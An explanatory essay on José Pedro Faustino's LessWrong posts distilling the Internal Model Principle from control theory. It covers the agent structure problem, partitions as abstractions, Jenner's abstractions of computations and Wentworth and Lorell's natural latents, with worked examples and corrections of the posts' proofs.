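# José Pedro Faustino's writing on abstraction and agents as computations

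## The questions behind Faustino's work

José Pedro Faustino writes about the mathematics of agents on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often post their work. Two of his posts, *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* and *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, work through a theorem from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how one device regulates another. The theorem gives conditions under which a regulating device must contain a model of its surroundings. Faustino wants to know how far such a theorem can help answer the broader question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one.

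### The Dovetail fellowship

Faustino wrote both posts as a fellow at Dovetail, a small research group led by Alex Altair, an independent researcher. He was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo when Dovetail's *Contributors* page listed him in 2025. He first heard of AI safety at Condor Camp, a camp for Brazilian students, and later created and taught a deep learning programme for its alumni.

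Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* says that fourteen people applied, Altair accepted three, and a fourth fellow carried over from an earlier project of his. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI, funded the fellowship. Fellows earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 the fellowship had spent about $24,000 on roughly a thousand hours of research. After three months the fellows had produced four explainers, two posts with original results that Altair calls small, and two opinion pieces. They had written no papers, mainly because Altair thought they had no results yet that deserved one. In his experience, it takes about three months to bring people up to speed.

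Altair defends the emphasis on explainers by arguing that most research is poorly explained, because the people who find results are not especially likely to be good at communicating them and academic incentives reward papers that are hard to read. He adds that newcomers to a paper have to understand it anyway, and writing down what they understand reveals the gaps. He concedes that a good explainer takes a long time to write, which leaves less time to look for new results.

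Faustino's posts are explainers in this sense. The theorem comes from the control theorists Cai and Wonham, and Faustino contributes a simplified version, examples, a list of weaknesses and some proposals for extending the result. Alfred Harwood also explained the theorem, in *The internal model principle a straightforward explanation*, which he wrote during the same fellowship. Altair looked into paying contractors to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but concluded that it would cost too much. *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* announced the fellows' online talks, and Faustino titled his "Agent Structure Problem and Internal Model Principle". He was interested in the theorem as a possible way to approach the agent structure problem.

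### Behaviour and structure

The problem comes from agent foundations. The blog post *61. Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* (2025) describes this field as the most general possible study of mind-like things that act for reasons and towards goals. Researchers look for what all such things have in common, and they rely more on mathematics than on experiments with existing AI systems. They have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Altair calls the field pre-paradigmatic in *About this wiki* and thinks most of its researchers would accept very few statements about it unchanged.

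Even the word "agent" is open to dispute. A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, quoted in Willison (2025), defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, and its examples include worms, dogs, companies and thermostats. *61. Atoms to Agents* calls humans and cats agents without qualification, but writes "maybe" for bacteria and puts three question marks after thermostats. Separating what a thing does from how it works inside removes much of this uncertainty.

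Three different devices could keep a room at 20 °C. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the target and switches the heater on or off. A planner has a model of the house, including how fast heat leaks through the walls and when the sun reaches the windows. It tries out several heating schedules in the model, compares the results and carries out the best one. A lookup table lists an action for every possible history of sensor readings. It finds the row that matches the readings so far and performs the action listed there, without using a model or trying out alternatives.

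Suppose somebody fills in the table by running the planner on every possible history and copying down its choices. The two devices then act identically in every situation the table covers, so no test of their behaviour in those situations can tell them apart, even though they have almost nothing in common inside. The table needs a row for each possible history, and if the sensor has 50 possible readings and takes one every hour for a day, there are 50²⁴ histories, or about 6 × 10⁴⁰. The thermostat may do about as well as the planner on an ordinary winter day, so good performance under a narrow range of conditions is weak evidence about what is inside a device.

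Agent-like behaviour means reliably bringing about some outcome in many different circumstances. Faustino uses "agent-like structure" informally to mean an internal model together with a search process. Of the three devices, only the planner clearly has both. He expects a lookup table to have less agent structure than any other policy, however well it performs.

### The agent structure problem

The central conjecture is that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls it pre-formal, meaning that nobody has yet fixed the definitions a proof would need. The conjecture includes the word "probably" because of the lookup table, and it is false unless such tables are somehow excluded or discounted.

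The idea has precedents outside agent foundations, but within the field Dovetail traces it to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. It became popular when John Wentworth set out his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Wentworth considers a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, and does so robustly, so that disturbances do not easily stop it. He asks whether such a system must contain a model of the world and a search process. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes a loose mathematical setting for the question, with a class of policies, a class of environments and a number for how much agent structure each policy has. Faustino works from Altair's version and quotes its central question: "Under which conditions does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure?"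 An answer could be a list of assumptions about the environment, or about which policies are considered, under which the implication holds, rather than a plain yes or no.

Dovetail thinks either outcome would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, an observer could bound how agentic a system is from its external behaviour alone. Developers of machine learning systems already measure performance during training. If the conjecture is false, some systems perform reliably well in a wide range of environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. Society could then build useful systems with more confidence, and developers would feel less economic pressure to build riskier ones.

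The hopeful half of this seems too quick, because it assumes that agents are the more dangerous type of AI system and that the danger lies in their structure. A table copied from a harmful planner would do the same harm in every situation it covers. The table has no way of coping with a situation that nobody entered. This does limit the damage it can do, but it is less reassuring than "not an agent" suggests.

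If proved, the conjecture would be an example of what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a result stating which internal structure a system must have if some process selected it for certain behaviour. The process might be evolution, training, or engineers discarding designs that fail. Dovetail's *Our Writings* gives the template as "agents selected under criteria X has property Y", where Y could be a world model, general-purpose search or modularity. Such a theorem applies only to systems that pass the selection, so it doesn't limit what someone could build by hand.

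The best-known candidate is the Good Regulator Theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People still debate whether their mathematics supports the slogan. Faustino writes that the Internal Model Principle, the subject of his own posts, could be another candidate. Dovetail has since continued in the same direction. The early 2026 programme in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* included a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending a proof that general agents contain world models, so that it also covers agents that are not deterministic and see only part of their environment.

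### States, updates and partitions

A theorem about structure needs a description of the inside of a system, and Faustino uses one of the simplest available. A system has a state set X, which contains every configuration it can be in, and an update rule α: X → X, which takes each state to the next. If the system is in state x now, it will be in α(x) after one step and in α(α(x)) after two. Time moves in separate steps, and the updates involve no randomness. For example, X could be the seven days of the week, with α taking Monday to Tuesday and so on, and Sunday back to Monday.

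In the barest sense, treating an agent as a computation means describing it by a set of states and an update rule. Faustino's two posts call this "discrete dynamics", but "computation" is common elsewhere in the field. *Research agenda*, another researcher's plan for formalizing abstractions of computations, uses the word for whatever a neural network is running and treats an abstraction as a partial description that leaves out irrelevant details.

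This notation is enough to make the gap between behaviour and structure exact. Suppose a lamp flashes on every third tick of a clock. A counter that cycles through the states 0, 1 and 2 can drive it by lighting the lamp at 0. A counter with six states can produce the same flashes forever by lighting the lamp at 0 and at 3. A counter with only two states cannot, because the pattern repeats every three ticks. The behaviour therefore sets a minimum number of states without determining the structure, and a selection theorem would have to do something similar for agents.

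An observation map, which Faustino writes γ, takes each state of one system to the state it produces in another. Suppose an office's heating controller has two states, "work" and "rest", and the day of the week determines which one it is in. Then γ takes Monday through Friday to "work", and Saturday and Sunday to "rest".

Such a map loses information, and its kernel records exactly what it loses. The kernel of γ is the relation that holds between two states when γ sends both to the same value:

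ker γ = {(x, y) : γ(x) = γ(y)}

In linear algebra, a kernel is the set of vectors that a map sends to zero. Here it is a relation on the whole state set, which holds between two states when the map sends them to the same value. It relates Monday to Thursday but not to Saturday, so it divides the week into a group of five days and a group of two. A division that puts every state in exactly one group is a partition, and Faustino calls the groups cells. A partition and the relation "is in the same cell as" each determine the other, so he uses them interchangeably.

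Faustino takes his illustration of what a partition means from Cai and Wonham. Their voltmeter is perfectly accurate but displays only steps of 0.01 V. A reading of 1.23 means that the true voltage lies between 1.225 and 1.235, and the meter gives no way of narrowing it down further. The meter thus divides the line of possible voltages into intervals 0.01 V long, and all that anyone knows about a measured voltage is which interval it is in. (For a strict partition, each boundary voltage has to belong to one side only.)

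Faustino compares partitions by writing E₁ ≤ E₂ when every pair of states that E₁ groups together is also together in E₂. E₁ is then the finer partition and provides more information. The sign can seem backwards at first, because a smaller relation means more knowledge. The heating controller's kernel contains 29 of the 49 ordered pairs of days, made up of 25 pairs of working days and 4 pairs of weekend days. The finest possible partition puts each day in its own cell and contains only the 7 pairs of a day with itself. Faustino writes it ⊥, read "bottom", and a map with this kernel loses no information.

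"Finer" is stricter than "more precise". A voltmeter that rounds to 0.001 V is more precise than one that rounds to 0.01 V, but its partition is not finer. When it reads 1.225, the true voltage may be on either side of the point where the coarser meter switches from 1.22 to 1.23, so neither meter's reading always determines the other's. Reading both together gives a finer partition than either gives alone. In general, combining two observations keeps only the pairs that both fail to separate. If the office also has a calendar that marks Tuesday and Thursday for rubbish collection, the controller and the calendar together split the week into three cells, and the number of unseparated pairs drops from 29 to 17.

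Faustino treats partitions as a way to represent information. They can also be read as abstractions, because grouping states means ignoring the differences between them, but he does not make that connection in his posts.

Nothing so far has used the update rule, and adding it creates a problem. The heating controller is in the state "work" on both Thursday and Friday, but one step later it should still be in "work" after Thursday and in "rest" after Friday. Its present state does not determine its next one, so the controller cannot run by itself and needs continual input from the calendar. The partition is incompatible with the update rule, whereas the Internal Model Principle starts from systems in which the two are compatible.

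## When one system contains a model of another

For Faustino, a model is a relation between two systems that each have their own update rule. System A has states XA and rule αA, system B has states XB and rule αB, and an observation map γ: XB → XA carries information from B to A. A models B if

αA∘γ = γ∘αB, and γ is injective.

The symbol ∘ means "after", so γ∘αB means updating B and then observing the result. The equation compares this with observing B and then letting A update alone. If both always give the same state of A, then A tracks B without observing it again. "Injective" means that different states of B go to different states of A, or ker γ = ⊥ in partition notation. Without this requirement, a one-state system would count as a model of everything, because it satisfies the equation trivially.

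Faustino takes his theorem from Wonham and Cai's *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2019). Wonham had published an abstract version in 1976. In the first post, Faustino simplifies the theorem and sets it in a story about AI oversight, in which a friendly AI watches a much more powerful AI whose workings nobody understands. The powerful AI has a set of states X and an update rule α, and the map γ: X → XC gives the friendly AI's state for each state of the powerful AI. Faustino leaves out any state of the friendly AI that γ never produces, so γ is surjective. He warns readers not to get too caught up in the analogy.

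### Feedback and the even-odd walker

The feedback condition excludes cases like the heating controller on Thursday and Friday. Under this condition, states that look the same now still look the same after one update:

if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

Faustino also writes this as ker γ ≤ ker(γ∘α). It lets him construct an update rule αC for the observing system. For each state c in XC, he picks a state x with γ(x) = c and defines αC(c) as γ(α(x)). Feedback ensures that every such x gives the same result. The rule satisfies αC∘γ = γ∘α by construction. It is the only rule that does, because every c is γ(x) for some x, so the equation fixes αC(c).

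The converse also holds. If some rule αC satisfies the equation, two states with the same observation must have the same next observation, because αC computes the next observation from the current one. Feedback is therefore necessary and sufficient for the observing system to run on its own.

In Faustino's first example, a robot walks along the whole numbers, moving one to the right at every step, so α(n) = n + 1. The controller registers only whether the robot's position is even or odd. Adding one to an even number always gives an odd number, and adding one to an odd number always gives an even number, so feedback holds and αC alternates between "even" and "odd". The controller's state therefore always matches the parity of the robot's position. But the controller has the same state for positions 4 and 10, and nothing in it corresponds to the robot's movement to the right. It tracks the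 robot and models its parity, but it is not a faithful model of the robot.

### Observability and the doubling map

From a starting state x, the observing system can only ever receive the sequence γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α²(x)) and so on, where α² stands for two updates in a row. The observability condition requires any two different states to produce sequences that differ somewhere:

⋂ₙ ker(γ∘αⁿ) = ⊥, for n = 0, 1, 2, …

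The intersection combines the partitions from all the observations. The even-odd walker fails the condition because 4 and 10 both produce even, odd, even, odd forever.

The heating controller passes the test. Each starting day gives a different sequence of five daily readings, so five readings always identify the starting day. For example, starting on a Monday gives "work" five times, while starting on a Tuesday gives "work" four times and then "rest". Four readings are not enough, because Monday and Tuesday both give "work" four times.

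Faustino's example is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary notation, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left, so 0.011 becomes 0.11. If γ gives the first binary digit, successive observations give all the original number's digits in order. Some numbers have two binary expansions (a half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…), so the example needs a convention that picks one. Under that convention, different numbers have different digit sequences, and observability holds.

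Feedback fails for the same map. In binary, 1/8 is 0.001 and 3/8 is 0.011, so the first digit after the point is 0 for both. After one update they become 1/4 and 3/4, whose first digits are 0 and 1. A controller that stores only the first digit therefore cannot work out what that digit will be after the update.

Faustino describes observability as "infinite precision" and distinguishes it from "perfect information", where one observation identifies the state. He writes that under observability the state becomes uniquely determined after enough steps. A finite number of steps is enough for a finite system but not for the doubling map, where n binary digits only narrow the state to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ.

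### Why the two conditions make γ a bijection

Suppose both conditions hold and γ(x) = γ(y). By feedback, α(x) and α(y) also look the same. Applying feedback again shows that α²(x) and α²(y) look the same, and so on for every later step. So x and y produce identical observations forever, and by observability, x = y. This means γ is injective. It is also surjective by construction, so it is a bijection, a one-to-one matching between all of X and all of XC.

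Faustino puts the same proof in terms of kernels. Feedback gives a chain,

ker γ ≤ ker(γ∘α) ≤ ker(γ∘α²) ≤ …,

whose intersection is its smallest member, ker γ. Observability makes that intersection ⊥, so ker γ = ⊥.

The two systems are then isomorphic, meaning they are the same system with different state labels. An office controller that must run without the calendar needs seven states, one for each day, even though it issues only two commands.

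Faustino is not satisfied with this result. The two conditions hold exactly when γ is a bijection, so no map that loses information can satisfy them. The friendly AI would need a separate state for every state of the powerful one, but he expects the weaker system to have fewer. In the second post, he tries to loosen these requirements by following Wonham and Cai's general theorem.

### The general theorem

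The general theorem comes from problems such as keeping a chemical plant at a constant temperature while the weather changes. A controller could measure the outside temperature and adjust the heaters and air conditioning one step later. The theorem is about a controller that makes the right adjustments as the weather changes, without measuring the weather.

X is now the set of states of the whole world, including the environment, the controller and the plant, and α updates all of it. The environment runs by itself, with its own states XE and update rule αE. A map iE places each environment state in the world by combining it with particular states of the controller and the plant. Faustino requires iE to be injective and to satisfy iE∘αE = α∘iE, so that the environment evolves the same way in the world as on its own. He writes X̃E for the set of world states that iE produces, and α takes every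 state in this set to a state in the same set.

Next he picks out a set K of good states, such as those in which the plant has the right temperature. An update may lead out of K. The map γ: X → XC now gives the controller's part of a world state. The conditions become:

- **Feedback on K:** two good states with the same controller state still have the same controller state after one update.
- **Regulation:** X̃E ⊆ K, so every state of the environment, placed in the world, is a good state.
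- **Observability on X̃E:** any two different states in X̃E eventually produce different controller states.

Faustino limits feedback to K because a controller may need outside information before the system has settled. Harwood admits in *The Internal Model Principle* that a controller which ignores its environment at first seemed to him the opposite of feedback. The name makes sense given how engineers build regulators, which compare the plant's output with a target and send the difference to the controller as an error signal. In a good state the error is zero, so the controller receives no signal and only its own state can affect what it does next. Wonham (2018) defines error feedback this way in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*.

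The theorem has three conclusions:

1. Exactly one update rule αC: XC → XC satisfies αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K. The proof is the same as before, with K in place of X.
2. The same equation holds on X̃E, so the controller tracks the environment. This needs only the previous conclusion and regulation, which puts X̃E inside K.
3. γ is injective on X̃E, so the controller is a faithful model. This uses feedback, regulation and observability, as well as the fact that updates never lead out of X̃E.

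The rule αC also depends on the assumption that γ(K) = XC. Faustino defines XC as γ(X), all the controller states that occur anywhere in the world, but his proof takes each of them from a state in K. If some controller state occurred only in bad states, those outside K, the equation would not constrain what follows it, and αC would not be unique. Faustino mentions the requirement later in the post and checks it in his example. Harwood treats it as a definition, so that XC contains only the controller states that occur in K.

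To prove that γ is injective on X̃E, Faustino repeats the chain of kernels on that set. He mistakenly writes that the kernel of γ∘αⁿ on K is contained in its kernel on the smaller set X̃E. The containment goes the other way, because restricting the map to a smaller set can only remove pairs of states from its kernel. The next line of his proof has the correct direction, and the conclusion stands. He also did not need to use K, since he had already stated observability for X̃E itself.

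Faustino defines the internal model as the set γ(X̃E) together with the rule αC on it. The controller must have at least as many states as the environment, but it can have far fewer than the whole world. This removes his main objection to the simple version, because γ may now lose information about the world as long as it maps different states in X̃E to different controller states.

Harwood's version of the theorem does not use the map iE. He originally described the matching states as a numbered sequence of pairs, each containing one environment state and one controller state. A reader, Winter Cross, asked whether they could instead form a cycle or merge into one state. Harwood agreed that both can happen, and added that the same environment state may even occur with two different controller states. Faustino's setup excludes that last case within X̃E, because iE gives each environment state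 exactly one place in the world.

### A target on a circle

Faustino's worked example has a target and an agent on a circle of N squares, numbered from 0 to N − 1. In world state (i, j), the target is on square i and the agent is on square j. The target always moves one square to the right. The agent moves with it if they are on the same square, and otherwise stays where it is. The good states are those with i = j. The function γ is defined by γ(i, j) = j.

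With four squares and a start at (1, 3), the world goes through

(1, 3) → (2, 3) → (3, 3) → (0, 0),

and after that the two move around the circle together. The agent is supposed to be pursuing the target, but it actually waits until the target arrives.

The agent is on square 3 in both (2, 3) and (3, 3). It stays there after (2, 3) but moves to square 0 after (3, 3), so feedback fails on the world as a whole. Feedback holds on K, because there the agent's square also determines the target's. The general theorem applies here, but the simple one does not.

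Faustino gives the controller's rule as "j if i ≠ j, and j + 1 if i = j", counting round the circle so that 0 follows N − 1. This cannot be αC, because αC takes only j as input. The theorem determines αC from good states alone, where i = j, so αC(j) = j + 1. His formula describes the agent's behaviour in the whole world, including the bad states, where it still depends on the target.

His check of observability also has a gap. He derives it from feedback, regulation and the fact that updates never leave X̃E. But the even-odd walker has all three if every state counts as good and belongs to the environment, and it is still not observable. In the circle example, observability holds simply because the agent's square is different in each of the states (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). This already makes γ injective on X̃E, so the theorem's last conclusion adds nothing new.

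Wonham also assumes that the world ends up in X̃E from every starting state. Faustino drops this assumption. The circle satisfies it, since with four squares the target reaches the agent within three steps. None of the three conclusions depends on the assumption, but without it the theorem also covers a controller that never reaches a good state unless it starts in one.

### How much the assumptions already contain

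Faustino explains the result with a dog chasing a beetle. One dog runs to where it sees the beetle, then runs to its new place when it has moved. Another understands how the beetle moves and runs to where it will be. He correctly writes that the theorem guarantees the second kind of chase for any dog that meets the conditions, but the conditions exclude much of what dogs do. A dog that catches the beetle and stays with it by watching closely isn't running on its own, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Good performance alone does not lead to a model here, because the premise of feedback on K already assumes the controller's independence.

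A reader of Harwood's explainer made a similar objection. Because the world is deterministic, its present state fixes its whole future. Under observability, each such future corresponds to a different sequence of controller states, and since the controller runs on its own, its present state fixes that sequence. World states and controller states must then match one to one, so the reader asked whether the theorem was assuming its conclusion. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right." He thinks the interesting claim is that real controllers meet these assumptions when they are doing their job, which is an empirical question the proof doesn't address.

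Wonham offers a way to derive feedback instead of assuming it, which Faustino's posts do not cover. He introduces parameters that alter the environment, the controller and the plant separately, and requires perfect regulation for every combination of their values. He also assumes that varying the environment's and the plant's parameters can take both through all their states while the controller's state stays the same. Under these assumptions, the controller's next state must be the same in all those cases, so it can depend only on the controller's present state. This justifies feedback better than an appeal to how regulators are usually built. The requirement is still demanding, because the controller has to succeed under every change to its surroundings even though its own state does not reflect the change.

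Faustino says non-trivial examples are very hard to find, especially ones that satisfy both feedback and observability, and he asks readers to send him any they know. The proofs help explain why. The two conditions hold together only if the controller's states already match the environment's one to one. Conversely, if the states match this way and X̃E is taken as the set of good states, both conditions follow automatically. Examples are therefore easy to produce but rarely surprising. Harwood's *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) mentions two clocks in different towns, and Imran Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that such a definition of a model is far too permissive.

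Wonham's example from engineering is more useful. Many industrial controllers contain an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. Once the error is zero, the integrator holds its value, which is the right model of a constant target. Suppose the plant's output equals the stored value and the integrator adds half of the current error at each step. With a target of 20 and a stored value of 12, the errors are 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on, never reaching zero. The system therefore never enters K and the exact theorem never applies to it, although an engineer would accept the result after ten steps. Wonham avoids this by working with a finite set of states.

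The other limitation Faustino raises is determinism, because the theorem cannot represent decisions under uncertainty. He replies that the theorem describes systems after they have settled, and he expects many of these to be at least approximately deterministic. That is plausible for a well-insulated chemical plant, but approximate determinism is not enough for an exact theorem. If the target on the circle had a 1% chance of standing still at each step, the probability of a hundred steps without a surprise would be about 37%. After a surprise at (3, 3), the agent would be on square 0 with the target still on 3. The agent would then wait one step for the target to catch up, which it could do only because outside K it still responds to the target's position.

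## What an abstraction keeps and what it discards

LessWrong's reference page *Abstraction* describes abstraction as simplifying a system by keeping only the features needed for some purpose. A coarse-graining, or partition of the system's states, is the simplest way to do this. Faustino's two posts on the Internal Model Principle contain the material for such an account of abstraction, though he does not give the account himself.

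### The feedback condition as a test

A grouping of a computation's states is a useful abstraction if someone can forget the details, run the simplified version alone and still end up in the right group. Many groupings don't allow this. Faustino uses the feedback condition to make sure a controller can run on its own, but it can also be read as a test for abstractions, requiring that states in the same group still share a group after one update.

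For example, a counter might have the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, going up by one at each step and returning from 3 to 0. Grouping its states by parity passes the test, because even states always lead to odd ones and odd states to even ones. Grouping them as {0, 1} and {2, 3} fails, because the current group doesn't determine the next one. From 0 the counter moves to 1 and stays in the first group, but from 1 it moves to 2, which is in the second.

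Both groupings discard the same amount of information. In binary the four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so parity is the right-hand digit and the other grouping is the left-hand digit. The right-hand digit flips at every step, whatever the left-hand digit is. The left-hand digit flips only when the right-hand digit is 1, so nobody can compute its next value without also knowing the right-hand digit.

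Of the 15 ways to partition four states, only three pass: full detail, parity, and everything in one group. If a passing grouping puts 0 and 1 together, it must also put their successors, 1 and 2, together, and then 2 and 3, so all four states end up in one group. The same happens with any other pair of neighbours, including 3 and 0. A grouping that puts 0 and 2 together must also put 1 and 3 together, which gives parity.

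The argument extends to a cycle of any length N. The groupings that pass put together states that are d steps apart, for some d that divides N. A twelve-hour clock has six such groupings, out of more than four million partitions. The week has only two, because seven is prime. One keeps every day separate, and the other puts all seven days in a single group. So no two-way division of the week, including the heating controller's division into working days and weekends, could run without the calendar.

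Which partitions pass depends on the update rule. If the four-state counter jams and stays in whatever state it is in, all 15 partitions pass.

### Why a faithful model is not an abstraction

Faustino's definition of a model does not fit abstractions. Its equation accepts all three of the counter's passing groupings, even the one that lumps everything together, but the definition also requires γ to be injective. An injective γ cannot discard anything, so only the grouping that keeps full detail qualifies. Parity discards some detail but not all of it, so the definition excludes it, and in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle* Faustino can say only that his even-odd controller simulates the robot "in some weak sense".

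Faustino's general theorem lets the controller ignore differences in the rest of the world, but not between states of the environment. Any abstraction of the environment has to happen earlier, when somebody decides what counts as one of its states. In *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, he considers a chemical plant whose environment consists of the outside temperature and pressure. If the plant also takes in water from outside, its quality matters too, because bad water can contaminate the reactions. He points out that a controller could have an internal model of temperature and pressure alone and still run the plant badly, and nothing in the theorem would reveal that the water had been left out.

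The theorem puts one limit on how anyone can simplify the environment, because the environment needs its own update rule. If the next temperature depends on humidity as well as on the present temperature and pressure, then temperature and pressure alone fail the feedback test as a description of the weather, and the theorem does not apply to them. Faustino also draws another check from the theorem, that the controller needs at least as many states as the environment, but this check is much weaker for infinite state sets. A line has as many points as a plane or a solid, so a single real number has enough values to represent temperature, pressure and water quality together.

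A purpose can pick out an abstraction between the two extremes, and Faustino's first post already contains the mathematics for this. His observability condition requires that no two different states produce the same observations forever. When the condition fails, grouping states that produce the same observations forever still gives a good abstraction. This grouping always passes the feedback test, because two states with the same future observations still have the same future observations one step later. It is also the coarsest passing grouping that preserves what γ observes, because any such grouping must separate two states if their observations ever differ.

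The six-state counter lights a lamp at 0 and 3. Sorting its states into "lit" and "dark" fails the test because 1 and 2 are both dark, but 1 leads to a dark state and 2 leads to a lit one. Sorting them by all their future flashes gives {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, which passes and amounts to the three-state counter. This keeps everything that matters for the lamp and discards only whether the counter is in the first or second half of its cycle. Sorting this way doesn't always reduce the number of states. Following the left-hand digit of the four-state counter requires all four states, because each one gives a different sequence of digits.

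### Jenner's abstractions of computations

Erik Jenner arrived at the same equation in his *Research agenda*, published in February 2023, while looking for ways to describe what a neural network is computing. The computation moves from one memory state to the next, and an abstraction maps each memory state to a simpler one. Jenner's consistency condition is that simplifying the state after a full step must give the same result as simplifying it first and then taking the abstract step. He also notes that the abstraction map can be taken to be surjective, in which case the abstract step is unique, like Faustino's αC.

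Mathematicians draw such conditions as commutative diagrams, in which different paths along the arrows give the same result. Jenner had already connected these diagrams to abstraction in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, posted in October 2022 according to LessWrong.

Faustino and Jenner use the equation for different purposes. Faustino's theorem starts with a controller that regulates well and derives something about its structure. Jenner starts with a computation and wants a framework that would give all its possible abstractions, then pick out the most useful ones for a specific purpose. The four-state counter has three abstractions. Nobody could list a neural network's abstractions by checking partitions one at a time, since even ten bits of memory have 1,024 states and vastly more partitions.

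Faustino and Jenner differ mainly over Jenner's second aim. Faustino's injectivity requirement allows only full detail, whatever the model is for. Jenner's framework allows both parity and the three-state version of the lamp's counter, but the equation alone cannot rank them, so ranking them requires a further standard for what is worth keeping.

### Natural latents

One option is for an abstraction to keep the information that different parts of a system share. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed this idea, and Altair and some of the fellows read Wentworth's posts on it together, according to the *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same probabilistic predictions about some observations. They may explain those observations with different latent variables, which are quantities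 that a model uses but doesn't observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

They divide the observations into parts, in the simplest case X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part determines Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

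The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, since the rolls have nothing else in common. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its picture, insofar as it can be determined from any one patch. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately, because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of chunks far apart have nothing else in common.

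A smaller example shows how each condition can fail. Let B, C₁ and C₂ be independent fair coin flips, each written as a bit. The observables are X₁ = (B, C₁) and X₂ = (B, C₂), so they share B and each has a private bit.

- B is a natural latent. Either observable reveals it, and once its value is fixed, only the independent private bits still vary.
- The pair (B, C₁) mediates, but it fails redundancy, because X₂ gives no information about C₁.
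- A constant is trivially redundant, but it fails mediation. If X₁ and X₂ were independent, they would disagree about B half the time, and in fact they never do.

Mediation therefore requires a latent to include everything the parts share, and redundancy requires it to include nothing else. Together they rule out both extremes that cause problems for Faustino's definition.

The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to split the observations, and that both of their latents mediate. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, each observable alone determines it, so it consists of shared information, which has to pass through Bob's latent because his mediates. Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For the guarantee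 to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent is (B, C₁) and Alice's is B, his determines hers but not the reverse. When both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in their labels.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only latent that each observable determines exactly is a constant, and a constant does not mediate because X₁ and X₂ are still correlated given it. Wentworth and Lorell say that interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and they measure the error as entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip.

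*Natural Latents* gives the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, then repeats the process. The two medians usually agree. The forum version of the paper puts the uncertainty about the median at roughly 0.058 bits for someone who knows the bias. Nearly all of it comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the possibilities and each leave about one bit of uncertainty.

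Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with stochastic natural latents, a looser kind. They thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one, as defined above, exists too, even when the conditions hold only approximately. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and said in an update that the problem was still open. The exact case is easy, but exact natural latents are less common in practice than approximate ones.

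### Probabilities and updates

The two conditions on natural latents concern only probabilities, while the feedback condition concerns only updates, so a grouping can pass either test and fail the other.

Both conditions can be applied to the four-state counter by letting every state be equally likely, with X₁ as the present state and X₂ as the next one. The present parity is redundant because the next state also reveals it. But it fails mediation, because knowing that the present state is even leaves both 0, which leads to 1, and 2, which leads to 3. The two states share more information than parity, and only the full state captures all of it. Parity therefore passes the feedback test here but is not a natural latent.

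Suppose the counter instead moves at random, one step forward or one step back with equal probability. From either 0 or 2, it goes to 1 or 3 with equal probability. Once the parity is fixed, the present state gives no further information about the next one, so parity mediates between them. Parity is also still redundant, so it is now a natural latent. The full state no longer qualifies, because the next state leaves two possibilities for the present one. Only parity still changes predictably, alternating at each step as before. Faustino's theorem cannot represent this counter because the counter's updates are not deterministic.

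A reader of an earlier forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, offered a related rule of thumb based on Wentworth's work: information tends to dissipate quickly, so information that persists is evidence of an abstraction. Parity in the random counter is a clear example.

Conversely, a natural latent can fail the feedback test. In the example with three bits, suppose that each update replaces B, in both observables, with the current value of C₁. B is a natural latent at every moment, but two states with the same B can have different values of C₁, and so different values of B after the update. The grouping by B therefore fails the test, and somebody who tracked only B could not predict its value one step ahead.

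### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Wentworth's broader claim is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides into two parts. First, the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same simple summaries. If the hypothesis is true, an AI system's concepts should often match human ones without anyone arranging it.

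Harwood rejects the hypothesis in a November 2024 post, *Abstractions are not Natural*. According to the summary on Dovetail's website, when cognitive systems settle on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar, not because of facts about the world. Martín Soto had published a conversation with Wentworth in February 2024, with a title describing natural abstractions as "observer-dependent".

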